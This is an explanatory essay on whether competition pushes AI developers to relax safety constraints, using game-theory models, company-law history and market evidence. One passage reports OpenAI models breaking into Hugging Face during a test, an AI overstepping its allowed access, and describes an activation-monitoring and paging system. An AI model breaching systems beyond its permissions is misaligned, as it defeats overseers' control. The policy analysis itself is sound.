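# Race to the bottom in AI safety constraints, and the case for disclosing competitive influence

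## What a safety constraint is and what a race to the bottom means

A race to the bottom in AI safety occurs when competing developers weaken the limits on their systems because rivals have weakened theirs, or because they expect rivals to do so. The worry mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude). Safety constraints are restrictions these companies place on their models and their own conduct to reduce harm. The constraints cost money, and customers who dislike one can often switch to a competitor. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, classes competitive pressure as a "risk amplifier", meaning that it makes other dangers, such as deliberate misuse, more likely and more severe. One possible remedy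 is disclosure, in which a developer that relaxes a constraint states publicly whether competition played a part in the decision. Whether this would help depends on what constraints cost and on when a series of relaxations is actually a race.

### What restrictions cost

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). The paper lists what a company gives up by developing AI carefully: time, money, performance, and revenue from products it declines to build. It adds that higher sales or avoided lawsuits may never make up for these losses. Today's restrictions fall into four rough groups according to what they mainly use up.

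A developer loses sales when it refuses some uses of its model. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, launched in November 2026, to look for weaknesses in software and show how an attacker could use them. At first the company offered it only to a few customers it had vetted, with other approved security professionals to follow within weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The model is clearly worth paying for, since OpenAI said its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that Mozilla rated as high severity. OpenAI loses a sale for each person outside the vetted group who would have paid, and that person becomes a rival's customer if the rival offers a similar model with less vetting.

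Safety constraints such as testing slow a company down. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It later held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

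Security and monitoring use computing power. Under the system that OpenAI introduced that August, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token (word fragment) it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model), though this varies a good deal between workloads. On a fixed stock of chips, a 20% overhead leaves five-sixths of the capacity for the work itself.

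*OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (The Next Web) reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so the company bears the cost. It also reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Leaving a model unmonitored has risks too. The model that got into Hugging Face was unmonitored because OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities, according to the chief scientist's account in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

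Limits on training can make a model less capable. OpenAI now holds that frontier models should be trained without live internet access, and it has cut its training clusters off from the internet. A model trained this way may be worse at work that needs the live web, though it is hard to tell from outside the company how much worse. Askell and colleagues give a simpler example of this trade-off, in which a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but slower.

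The groups overlap. Moving research into more isolated environments is a security measure, and OpenAI reports that it also caused long delays.

### Safety frameworks

Developers write many of these restrictions into a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards those capabilities require. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if a model reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field, the company does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership may approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time in September 2026. OpenAI's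 *Path to Astra* reports that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without a human directing each step.

Most of the promises in such frameworks are voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act impose some duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets them. OpenAI says its separate Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law now requires. A company can withdraw voluntary promises on its own authority. In August 2026, after a breach, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to strengthen safeguards. It would be equally free to weaken them, and some developers' frameworks expressly let a safeguard depend on what rivals do.

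### Three conditions

In a race to the bottom, each competitor sets its own standard of protection and lowers it because others have lowered theirs or because it expects them to. The standard ends up below what the competitors, or society, would have chosen jointly.

The bottom can be well above zero safety. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also benefit from launching early, do not generally race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and the market have together raised the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. For AI, they describe a much lower bottom, where companies keep cutting safety until winning is barely worth it to the winner.

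Competitors' joint interests can differ from society's. In a price war, every shop cuts prices because the others do, and all of them regret it, but buyers gain. Antitrust law exists partly to keep this kind of competition going. A price war does not meet the definition of a race to the bottom, because a price is not a standard of protection. Competition that weakens safety is different because it can harm both the companies and the public.

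Some similar cases differ from a race to the bottom. A developer that shortens its tests to save money, and would have done so without rivals, is cutting costs rather than responding to competition. A race to be first is a contest over speed, and developers can compete in one with their tests intact by hiring more people or buying more chips. But it often turns into a race to the bottom, because a company that trades safety work for speed improves its expected place and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to make the same trade. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may be worth little in AI, and that the pressure would then be weaker. A developer may also drop a restriction because it proved useless, in which case no protection is lost even if every rival does the same.

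In practice, a developer may have several reasons for loosening a constraint. Suppose that a developer loosens a filter because it kept blocking harmless requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and that a rival loosens a comparable filter (one aimed at the same harm and about as strong in effect) in the same month. Both companies loosened a standard, but the timing does not show that either did so because of the other. Both may have read the same complaints. To judge whether competition played a part, we need to ask whether the first developer would have loosened its filter if the rival had left its own unchanged. A dated internal decision from before the rival's announcement would be strong evidence that it would have.

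The result is also not obviously worse. Filters rarely block only harmless requests. Suppose this one blocked 1,000 requests a day, 990 of them harmless, and the looser version lets through 900 of the harmless ones and 2 of the 10 dangerous ones. Two companies deciding together might well have accepted that if the dangerous requests concerned shoplifting, but probably not if they concerned nerve agents. On the facts as first given, this is not a race to the bottom. It would be one if both companies were two months from finishing a better filter that would have let the nurse's request through and still caught all 10 dangerous ones, and each released the looser version because it expected the other to.

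Competition may have influenced the decision even in the innocent version, since the complaints may have come from customers who were threatening to leave. Competition can push a developer to correct a mistake, so a rival's influence on a decision is weaker evidence of a race to the bottom than it seems.

### The origin in company law

The idea comes from American company law, where the competitors were states. In 1933 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, by six votes to three, a Florida licence fee that rose with the number of shops a chain owned. The *Dissent of Justice Louis Brandeis* (1933) describes how states had given up their limits on the size and powers of companies. New York capped a company's capital at $2 million until 1881 and then at $5 million. New Jersey offered looser terms, and companies moved their legal home there. New York removed its cap in 1890, and in 1892 its governor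 approved a special charter for General Electric on the ground that the company would otherwise get one from New Jersey. Even so, the seven largest trusts in 1904 were all New Jersey companies.

Writers often credit Brandeis with the phrase "race to the bottom", but his own words were "The race was one not of diligence, but of laxity." He argued that the leading industrial states dropped the limits because they thought it futile to insist on them when any company could incorporate elsewhere, and because they wanted to keep some of the revenue and control, not because they had come to think the limits undesirable.

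The modern debate began with William Cary's 1974 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, "Federalism and Corporate Law: Reflections upon Delaware". Cary argued that Delaware, which had by then won the competition for company charters, earned so much from them that it wrote its law to please managers, often at shareholders' expense. He wanted Congress to set federal standards. Managers ultimately decide where a company incorporates, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017) explains, so a state that wants their business has reason to favour them over investors.

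Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, became a leading defender of the opposite view, that competition creates a race to the top by pushing states towards laws that serve shareholders. On this view, investors pay less for shares in a company whose legal home protects them badly, so managers who need capital have to care about that protection. The AI equivalent would be developers copying one another's stronger safety practices to win staff, customers or reputation. A later study, *The Delaware Delusion* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015), cast doubt on both sides. It looked at mergers between companies from different states, which in effect move the target company under the buyer's state law, and concluded that Delaware law neither adds nor subtracts value compared with the law of other states.

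After decades of work, scholars still disagree about whether the outcome was bad, even though the states' responses to one another are well documented. Similarly, a record of AI developers relaxing their rules one after another would not settle whether the outcome was bad. There is also reason to expect competition to do less to raise standards in AI. Romano's side relies on the people who bear the harm being able to see it and charge for it, as shareholders can, but many of the people an AI system might hurt have no dealings with its developer.

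### Harm to outsiders, and two kinds of dilemma

Economists use the term externality for harm that falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and so does not enter the developer's accounts. Askell and colleagues use the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians, who had no say in the choice of car, as well as the driver who chose it. Their AI example is software that courts use to judge whether an accused person is a risk before trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffer and the buyer may never notice. When a harm is very large, the company also has little financial reason to weigh the part that exceeds what it owns, because it cannot pay out more than that.

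When some of the harm from its work falls on others, a developer spends too little on prevention even if it has no competitors. Competition can reduce that spending further, in ways that depend on what each developer wants.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Two developers with the same costly safety restriction could face this dilemma. A developer that drops the restriction wins customers if its rival keeps it, and stops losing them if its rival has dropped it. Both therefore drop it, and they divide the customers much as before but sell riskier products.

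In an assurance game, each party wants to keep the standard only if the other does. Both developers would rather be careful together than win a few customers by being careless, but neither wants to be careful alone. They can settle into both being careful or both being careless.

The two are easy to confuse because either can end with both restrictions gone. Askell and colleagues define their problem broadly enough to cover both. An older definition requires that each party gain by defecting "regardless of what others do", which they change to "given what we expect others will do". They also believe that many AI companies would prefer risk levels closer to what is best for society, which would fit an assurance game, but employees of one such company made this judgment in 2019 without measuring it.

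This difference affects whether disclosure can help. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that learns its rival has kept a restriction is still tempted to drop its own, and only a change in the incentives, through law or liability for example, will help. In an assurance game, the same news may be enough for both developers to keep their restrictions, but a false rumour that the rival has relaxed may lead both to drop them.

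## How a developer that keeps a restriction loses business to one that drops it

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models that refuse the same kind of request, and each earns 100 a year. Customers would spend another 10 a year on the refused uses. B then drops its restriction while A keeps its own. B collects the 10 and takes 8 of A's revenue, because some of A's customers want the newly allowed use and prefer to buy everything from one supplier. A now earns 92 and B earns 118. B has undercut A, meaning that it won business by offering what A's restriction forbids. If A also drops its restriction, it wins back its old customers and the two split the new demand, so each earns 105.

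A developer that relaxes its restriction may also face lawsuits, bad press or resignations, and h stands for the total loss from these. Each developer that relaxes also causes a harm of 20 to people outside the market. The developer bears this harm only to the extent that a court, a regulator or public anger forces it to, and h already includes that share. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on h.

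### Four cases

A and B have the same payoffs. If B keeps its restriction, A earns 100 by keeping its own and 118 − h by relaxing it, so A earns more by relaxing when h is below 18. If B has already relaxed, A earns 92 by keeping its restriction and 105 − h by relaxing it, so A earns more by relaxing when h is below 13. Each developer earns 100 if both keep their restrictions and 105 − h if both relax them, so both are better off without the restrictions only when h is below 5.

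| Cost of relaxing (h) | Value used here | What happens | A and B earn | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 3 | Both relax | 102 each | 40 |
| 5 to 13 | 9 | Both relax | 96 each | 40 |
| 13 to 18 | 15 | One relaxes, the other holds | 103 and 92 | 20 |
| Above 18 | 20 | Both restrict | 100 each | 0 |

With h at 3, both developers relax and each gains 2. Together they gain 4, while outsiders lose 40. A and B would also have chosen to relax if they had agreed on one rule for both, so competition explains little of this outcome. The problem is that neither company pays for the harm. Customers also gain, but those who spent 10 on the new uses would have to value them at more than 40 to justify the harm to others.

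When h is 9, A earns more by relaxing its restriction, whatever B does. It earns 109 instead of 100 if B keeps its restriction, and 96 instead of 92 if B relaxes. The same is true for B, so both relax and each earns 96, which is 4 less than if both had kept their restrictions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and competition causes the harm here, since the companies lose along with the outsiders.

When h is 15, B can raise its earnings to 103 by relaxing its restriction while A keeps its own. A then earns 92, but would earn 90 if it relaxed too. A keeps its restriction only because relaxing would cost more than it brought in, though A may look like the more principled company. Either developer could be the one that relaxes, and each would prefer to be. Real developers have different costs, so a young company with little reputation to lose would probably relax first.

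If h is 20, a developer that relaxed its restriction alone would earn 98, so neither developer relaxes. A developer would be in this position if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

### What each developer expects of the other

So far A has known what B would do. Askell and colleagues analyse a similar two-company game in which each company has to guess what the other will do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B keeping its restriction. Relaxing then changes A's expected earnings by p(18 − h) + (1 − p)(13 − h), or 13 + 5p − h. The more likely A thinks B is to keep its restriction, the more A expects to gain by relaxing, because a company that relaxes alone gets all of the new demand. If h is 15, A relaxes when it thinks B is more than 40% likely to keep its restriction.

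Askell and colleagues generally expect trust to make cooperation easier, but they note an exception for games in which each side does best by doing the opposite of the other. Between 13 and 18, the example is such a game. A convincing promise from B to keep its restriction would tempt A to drop its own, so reassurance may not calm the race.

Trust helps if the blame for relaxing falls mainly on whoever goes first. Suppose h is 20 for a developer that relaxes alone but only 10 for each if both have relaxed, because critics and journalists have two targets and the practice has started to look normal. A developer that relaxes alone now earns 98, less than the 100 it earns if both keep their restrictions. A developer that follows its rival earns 95, more than the 92 it would earn by keeping its restriction. In this assurance game, both restrictions survive if each developer is more than 60% confident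 that the other will keep its own, and both can collapse if that confidence is lost. This example changes only how blame falls, and keeps the same customers and harm to outsiders as before.

The example also assumes that developers decide only once, which may make the problem look worse than it is. Askell and colleagues point out that these problems are usually easier to solve when companies interact repeatedly, since each can answer a defection with its own. With h at 9, a developer that drops the restriction first gains 9 in the first year. If its rival then drops it for good, the first developer earns 96 instead of 100 in every later year, and by the third of those years it has lost more than it gained. This prospect deters a developer only if its rival will notice the change and the developer cares about its earnings four years on. It does not deter a company that expects the next year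 to decide the whole market.

### What moves the numbers

The thresholds depend on the new demand, D, and the existing revenue, S, that moves to a developer that relaxes alone. Both developers gain from relaxing together when h is below D/2. A developer follows its rival when h is below D/2 + S, and it relaxes alone when h is below D + S. With D at 10 and S at 8, the thresholds are 5, 13 and 18.

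The range of costs that produces a prisoner's dilemma is therefore exactly as wide as S. If no customers switched developers, the thresholds would be 5, 5 and 10, and there would be no prisoner's dilemma. Developers would still relax the restriction when the cost of doing so was low, but they would no longer gain their rival's customers.

S is large when the products are alike and switching is easy. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%, but for coding ChatGPT had 39% and Claude 33%. A restriction on coding would therefore probably put more revenue at risk of moving between OpenAI and Anthropic than a restriction on, say, companionship. Zou also notes that assistants accumulate conversations, preferences and files, which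 makes an assistant harder to leave the longer a person has used it.

The example assumes that some customers want a single supplier, but many don't. About 43% of the users in the survey relied on different assistants for different tasks. A customer like that can take the refused request to B and leave everything else with A, so A loses little beyond business it had already turned down. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that apps also commonly used several models at once on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models. Some new models mainly attracted new users, while others mainly took demand from rivals. In terms of the example, some had a large D and others a large S. Yet a customer who already has accounts with both companies can also move the rest of its work in an afternoon, so using several models may not protect A.

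A developer that refuses a request can lose more than that request if the user stops coming back. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect for 15 models from two large collections of chat logs, without running an experiment. Models are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did next gives an estimate of the refusal's effect. Among the models that the data could measure precisely, a refusal lowered later re-engagement by 3 to 17 percentage points for about half. The rest showed no distinguishable effect, and one model appeared to gain, which Kireyev traced to users trying the refused request again. Refusals therefore probably reduce later use of some models, though a user who stops returning has not necessarily taken any money to a rival.

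Customer satisfaction also depends on how an assistant refuses. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how often an assistant declined and whether it explained why. When refusals were rare, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. Average satisfaction across all responses was still slightly lower than with no refusals (3.21 against 3.38), a difference that was barely statistically significant. A developer whose assistant refuses rarely and explains why may therefore keep most of its customers' goodwill.

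D depends on how much paying demand the restriction turns away, and a better-aimed restriction turns away less. If A and B had a filter that caught the same dangerous requests but turned away only 5 of demand, the thresholds would fall to 2.5, 10.5 and 13. Two developers with h at 15 would then both keep the restriction, whereas before, one of them would have relaxed it.

Liability raises h, the cost to a developer of relaxing the restriction. If h consisted only of compensation, a developer that paid for 25% of the harm would have an h of 5, and one that paid for 90% would have an h of 18. Increases within that range may not change what the developers do. Raising the share from 30% to 60% doubles the cost of relaxing, but both developers are still in the prisoner's dilemma, so they both relax and each earns 6 less. Liability would have to cover more of the harm to change their choice, so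 the lack of change at 60% does not show that liability is ineffective.

### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks competition can also raise standards. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down what that practice was. After a few do so, he writes, the other companies almost always take much more interest in it. Customers and the media "sometimes" have a similar effect. When Anthropic publishes a safety method, he adds, rivals can also adopt it without paying to invent it.

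In the example, staff who refuse to work for a company that relaxes its restriction add to h. If losing them would cost B another 6, h rises from 9 to 15, and one developer relaxes its restriction instead of two. That added loss would have to exceed 9 to keep both restrictions in place. Published methods can make a restriction cheaper to run or more precise, which reduces D. Customers who prefer the careful company reduce S.

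Recruitment could plausibly put pressure on developers because skilled AI researchers are scarce and can choose among employers. But that pressure applies only to practices that researchers care about and can see from outside, so an unannounced change to a filter's settings would probably never come up in a job interview.

There is some evidence of rivals following. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (its safety framework), it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version in September 2023. It also said that some companies had added classifiers much like its own, which are automated filters that screen requests and answers, to guard against bioweapons. The timing fits Amodei's account, but the other companies may have had their own reasons, as may two companies that loosen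 a filter in the same month. Publishing a framework also costs a company much less than giving up a market.

Anthropic put its current safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost, but it warned that this may not remain true for more capable models. The research institute RAND says that one security standard Anthropic would like to reach, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A race to the top works more easily with safeguards that cost little, because a developer gives up little by copying them.

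Amodei concedes that competition driving a race to the bottom "is very real", and he presents the race to the top as a way to counteract it. He says a company's example has more effect when that company is in the lead, but admits that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. A developer in A's position that loses business by keeping a restriction may therefore also lose some of the influence that was supposed to persuade B to follow it. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. That is in tension with the idea that safety pays for itself. Amodei's company sells partly on its reputation for care, which gives him a commercial interest in the more hopeful account. His admissions therefore carry more weight than his claim that the race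 to the top has a strong effect.

Talking about danger can also hurt a company's reputation. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) compared Anthropic with the airlines, which stopped using the word "safe" in their marketing because it reminded passengers that flying might not be. An aviation security expert told the magazine that the 1988 bombing of a flight over Lockerbie finally ended the practice. If customers react to AI in the same way, a developer may get little credit for a restriction that it has to explain by describing a catastrophe. Airlines could stop talking about safety without becoming less safe, but an AI developer that stops talking about its restrictions gives up the publicity that Amodei's race to the top depends on.

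### Why safe products usually sell

Outside AI, economists generally accept that companies have selfish reasons to make safe products. Askell and colleagues give three. Buyers avoid a product they know is dangerous or pay less for it, and its maker's reputation suffers. Courts can make the company compensate people it injures. Regulators can ban the unsafe version or fine its maker. In the example, liability and fines raise h, a ban removes the option of relaxing the restriction, and well-informed buyers can reverse the sign of S.

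Suppose buyers are cautious enough that B loses 8 in revenue to A when it relaxes its restriction alone. B also gains 10 from new demand, so it earns 102 − h, while A earns 108. Relaxing alone now pays only when h is below 2. Following never pays, because A would earn at most 105 by relaxing too, compared with 108 by keeping its restriction. With h at 3, both companies keep their restrictions and earn 100 each, although they would earn 102 each if they relaxed together. This reverses the usual prisoner's dilemma, because competition keeps the standard above the level the companies would choose if they could agree on a common rule, which benefits outsiders.

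Askell and colleagues think that buyers, courts and regulators put less pressure on AI companies to be safe than on companies in other industries. Buyers usually can't tell how risky a model is, much as airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane. If they wait to see which models fail, the harm will already have happened, and some of it may be irreversible. Developers also struggle to measure the risk, so an overconfident company may unintentionally underinvest in safety. Courts may find it hard to hold any one company responsible for a diffuse harm, such as declining trust in what people read online. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge to write good rules, and AI companies can generally move to another country if they dislike the rules.

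Very fast progress would weaken the supports further, because a company that could pull years ahead of its competitors in one step might care more about that prize than about anything customers or courts could do afterwards. This argument dates from 2019, before any company sold a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, and buyers have since had far more experience of AI products. But they still can't observe most of the harms that restrictions are meant to prevent, because those harms don't occur when the restrictions work.

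The same paper treats companies as interested only in profit, though it openly rejects that assumption. Managers and employees often care whether their products hurt people. In the example, this concern raises h even when no one outside the company would ever find out.

### A model of the supply chain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives a more formal analysis of when competition makes companies spend on safety. In the paper's setup, one AI provider supplies a model to several firms, which build it into competing products. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would damage the agency's reputation.

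The provider moves first and decides how much safety data (examples for training the model to behave safely) to collect. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the price of access, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and chooses how much to sell. The cost of accidents per unit sold is b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where b is the accident cost at the model's baseline level of safety, k is the firm's own data and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because general data help a particular business less than the firm's own data do. The exponent β sets how quickly the accident cost falls as data accumulate.

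The downstream firms generally reach a higher level of safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from the others. The firm gains from taking that business, but the industry as a whole does not, as in the upside-down prisoner's dilemma above. Under Tsoy's formulas, with products halfway between unrelated and identical and β set to 1, two competing firms aim for a safety level about 15% above the one that would maximise their joint profit. Ten firms aim for twice the joint-profit level.

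More competition can still make products less safe. With ten firms in the market, each earns much less than it would with two, so each has less to gain from cutting its costs. On the same assumptions, and as long as the firms collect some data themselves, each product's safety level is about a third lower with ten firms than with two. Competition makes the firms spend more than they would jointly agree to, but it also leaves each with less business to protect.

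The provider may invest too little to maximize industry profit. Its data make every firm's product safer, but it bargains with each firm over the price and gets only part of the improvement's value. If it gets half of that value under a flat subscription and ρ is one half, it collects about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, assuming that the firms still add to it. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but bargaining over fees one-to-one does not lead to such a payment. Frontier developers are the providers in this model, so the encouraging half of the result applies mostly to their customers.

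Making the provider liable would not necessarily help. Tsoy finds that if a regulator only moved part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees, and investment would stay the same. Adding new liability would increase investment if safety training could prevent most of the accidents, but it would also make the business less profitable, which would tend to reduce investment.

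The model leaves out much of what makes A's position difficult. Its safety investments never make the product less useful, so a rival can't win customers by allowing what another developer forbids. It covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. In its basic form, the provider pays nothing for accidents and has no competitors. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers and some obstacle to switching between them, and finds that rivalry lowers their fees without changing how much anyone invests in safety. This result is reassuring about safety work that customers don't notice or are glad to have, but it has little bearing on refusals that send them elsewhere.

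### What customers pay for

The hopeful view depends on buyers who will give up something for safety, and there is evidence that some businesses care about it. For *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) interviewed a manager at the business software company Salesforce. The manager said that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn also reports that many business customers felt Claude was harder to trick into revealing company secrets or producing hate speech.

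But Kahn attributes Claude's success with businesses largely to its performance, above all at writing code. Rival models were considerably cheaper, but most businesses were willing to pay more for a small gain in accuracy on essential tasks. He noted that this could change as the performance gap between models narrowed. The head of Anthropic's Americas operation described trust mainly as confidence that the model would do what the customer asked. None of this shows how much extra a bank would pay for a safer model of equal quality.

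Sales data have the same problem. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on OpenRouter, found that demand was not very sensitive to price, and concluded that users will pay more for a model that is much better or has a "trust advantage". Models with one of these usually have the other, so high spending on an expensive model doesn't show which one customers were paying for.

Consumer surveys separate trust from quality a little better. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the odds that someone was willing to pay a monthly fee for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) were about 1.5 times as high for each step up in their trust in AI. Among those willing to pay, trust was not significantly related to how much they would pay. If businesses behave similarly, a reputation for safety could bring a developer more customers without letting it charge them more, and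 those customers might still make up for the ones it lost by refusing what they asked for.

Zou asked users to choose between imaginary subscriptions with different prices and privacy terms. They would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations. Among people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trustworthiness, 59% put Claude higher. But only 41% of people who knew of Claude and didn't use it placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou, who works for a company called Profound, concludes that trust comes more from use than from reputation, though people who already trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it. If Zou is right, a restriction will do little to attract customers who have never used the product.

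Nearly all of this demand comes from buyers who want protection for themselves, such as banks that want their secrets kept and consumers who want their chats kept private. Restrictions that protect other people don't meet that demand. For example, a customer who wants a model to find flaws in other people's software gains nothing from a rule against it, and the people this use might harm are not the ones buying the model.

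The hopeful view is therefore most convincing for restrictions that buyers want for themselves, such as safeguards against leaking company data. A developer that dropped one would lose customers, so both would keep it, as they do in the example when h is above 18. The pessimistic view fits restrictions on uses that customers want but that harm outsiders. If the companies pay almost nothing for the harm, h is below 5, and both relax the restriction and profit. If they pay for some of it, h is likely to fall between 5 and 13, where they face the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's recruits could raise a company's h above that range, but if they did so only for A, it would keep its restriction and go on losing 8 a year to B.

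## Racing to be first: models of how rivalry cuts safety effort

In the example of A and B, a developer that kept its restriction lost 8 of its 100 in yearly revenue. In a race for a prize, a much smaller disadvantage can cost far more. Suppose that whoever first builds a certain system earns 1,000 from it and the runner-up earns nothing. Two evenly matched developers would each expect to earn 500. If only one of them adds a week of testing, it can lose that whole 500, however little the testing cost, because finishing even a week late earns nothing.

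### How the runner-up limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, where s is the winner's own safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

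A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own. At e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that gives up all its precautions adds 1 to its score. That is a small gain if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it can decide the race if they range from 0 to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues find that the risk of disaster falls as µ rises or as enmity falls, and that teams take almost no precautions when µ is close to 0.

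Now suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The runner-up's AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. If the runner-up lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking when s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

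When enmity (e) is 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, but its expected payoff is about 0.1 whether or not it does. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%, and one that is ahead by 0.5 or more takes every precaution. If enmity rises to 1, leads of 0.1 and 0.4 leave disaster risks of 90% and 60%. The leader wins in all these cases, but the safety of its system depends on how close the runner-up is.

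Cutting safety effort leaves both teams worse off. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk of disaster is two-thirds. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a paper about having AI companies share extreme profits, gives a formula for each team's expected gain. In this case, each team can expect 1/6, compared with 1/2 if both took every precaution. This is a race to the bottom in the full sense because the teams themselves would have jointly chosen a higher standard.

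Enmity can also represent the money a team loses when another team wins. A runner-up that could still sell a good product would lose little, so its e would be low. If being first in AI is worth little, as Askell and colleagues thought possible, e is close to 0 and the leader can be careful even with a narrow lead.

### What people do in a race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once. Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds. The race has fewer rounds if a powerful AI system is near and more if it is far off. In each round, a developer acts either SAFE or UNSAFE. A SAFE developer pays for its precautions and moves one step. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and moves further, but it risks a disaster that it would suffer itself. This risk is proportional to the share of rounds in which it acts UNSAFE, so a developer that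 acts SAFE half of the time runs half of the full risk.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had people play a version of this race. The study recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one other participant. In each round the two companies split 4 units of money in proportion to their speed, and a company that chose Safe paid 1 for its precautions. Two Safe companies therefore earned 1 each, and two Unsafe companies earned 2 each. If only one company chose Unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6.

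A Safe choice moved a player one step, and an Unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every choice was Unsafe.

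These rules made a tiny lead very valuable. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win by half a step. Even in the 90% group, the player's risk of a setback would be only 10%, and their expected earnings would be about 99.

From the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, although the researchers had predicted before the experiment that the rate would be lower in the 90% group. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the rate was 64%. A separate test of each player's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

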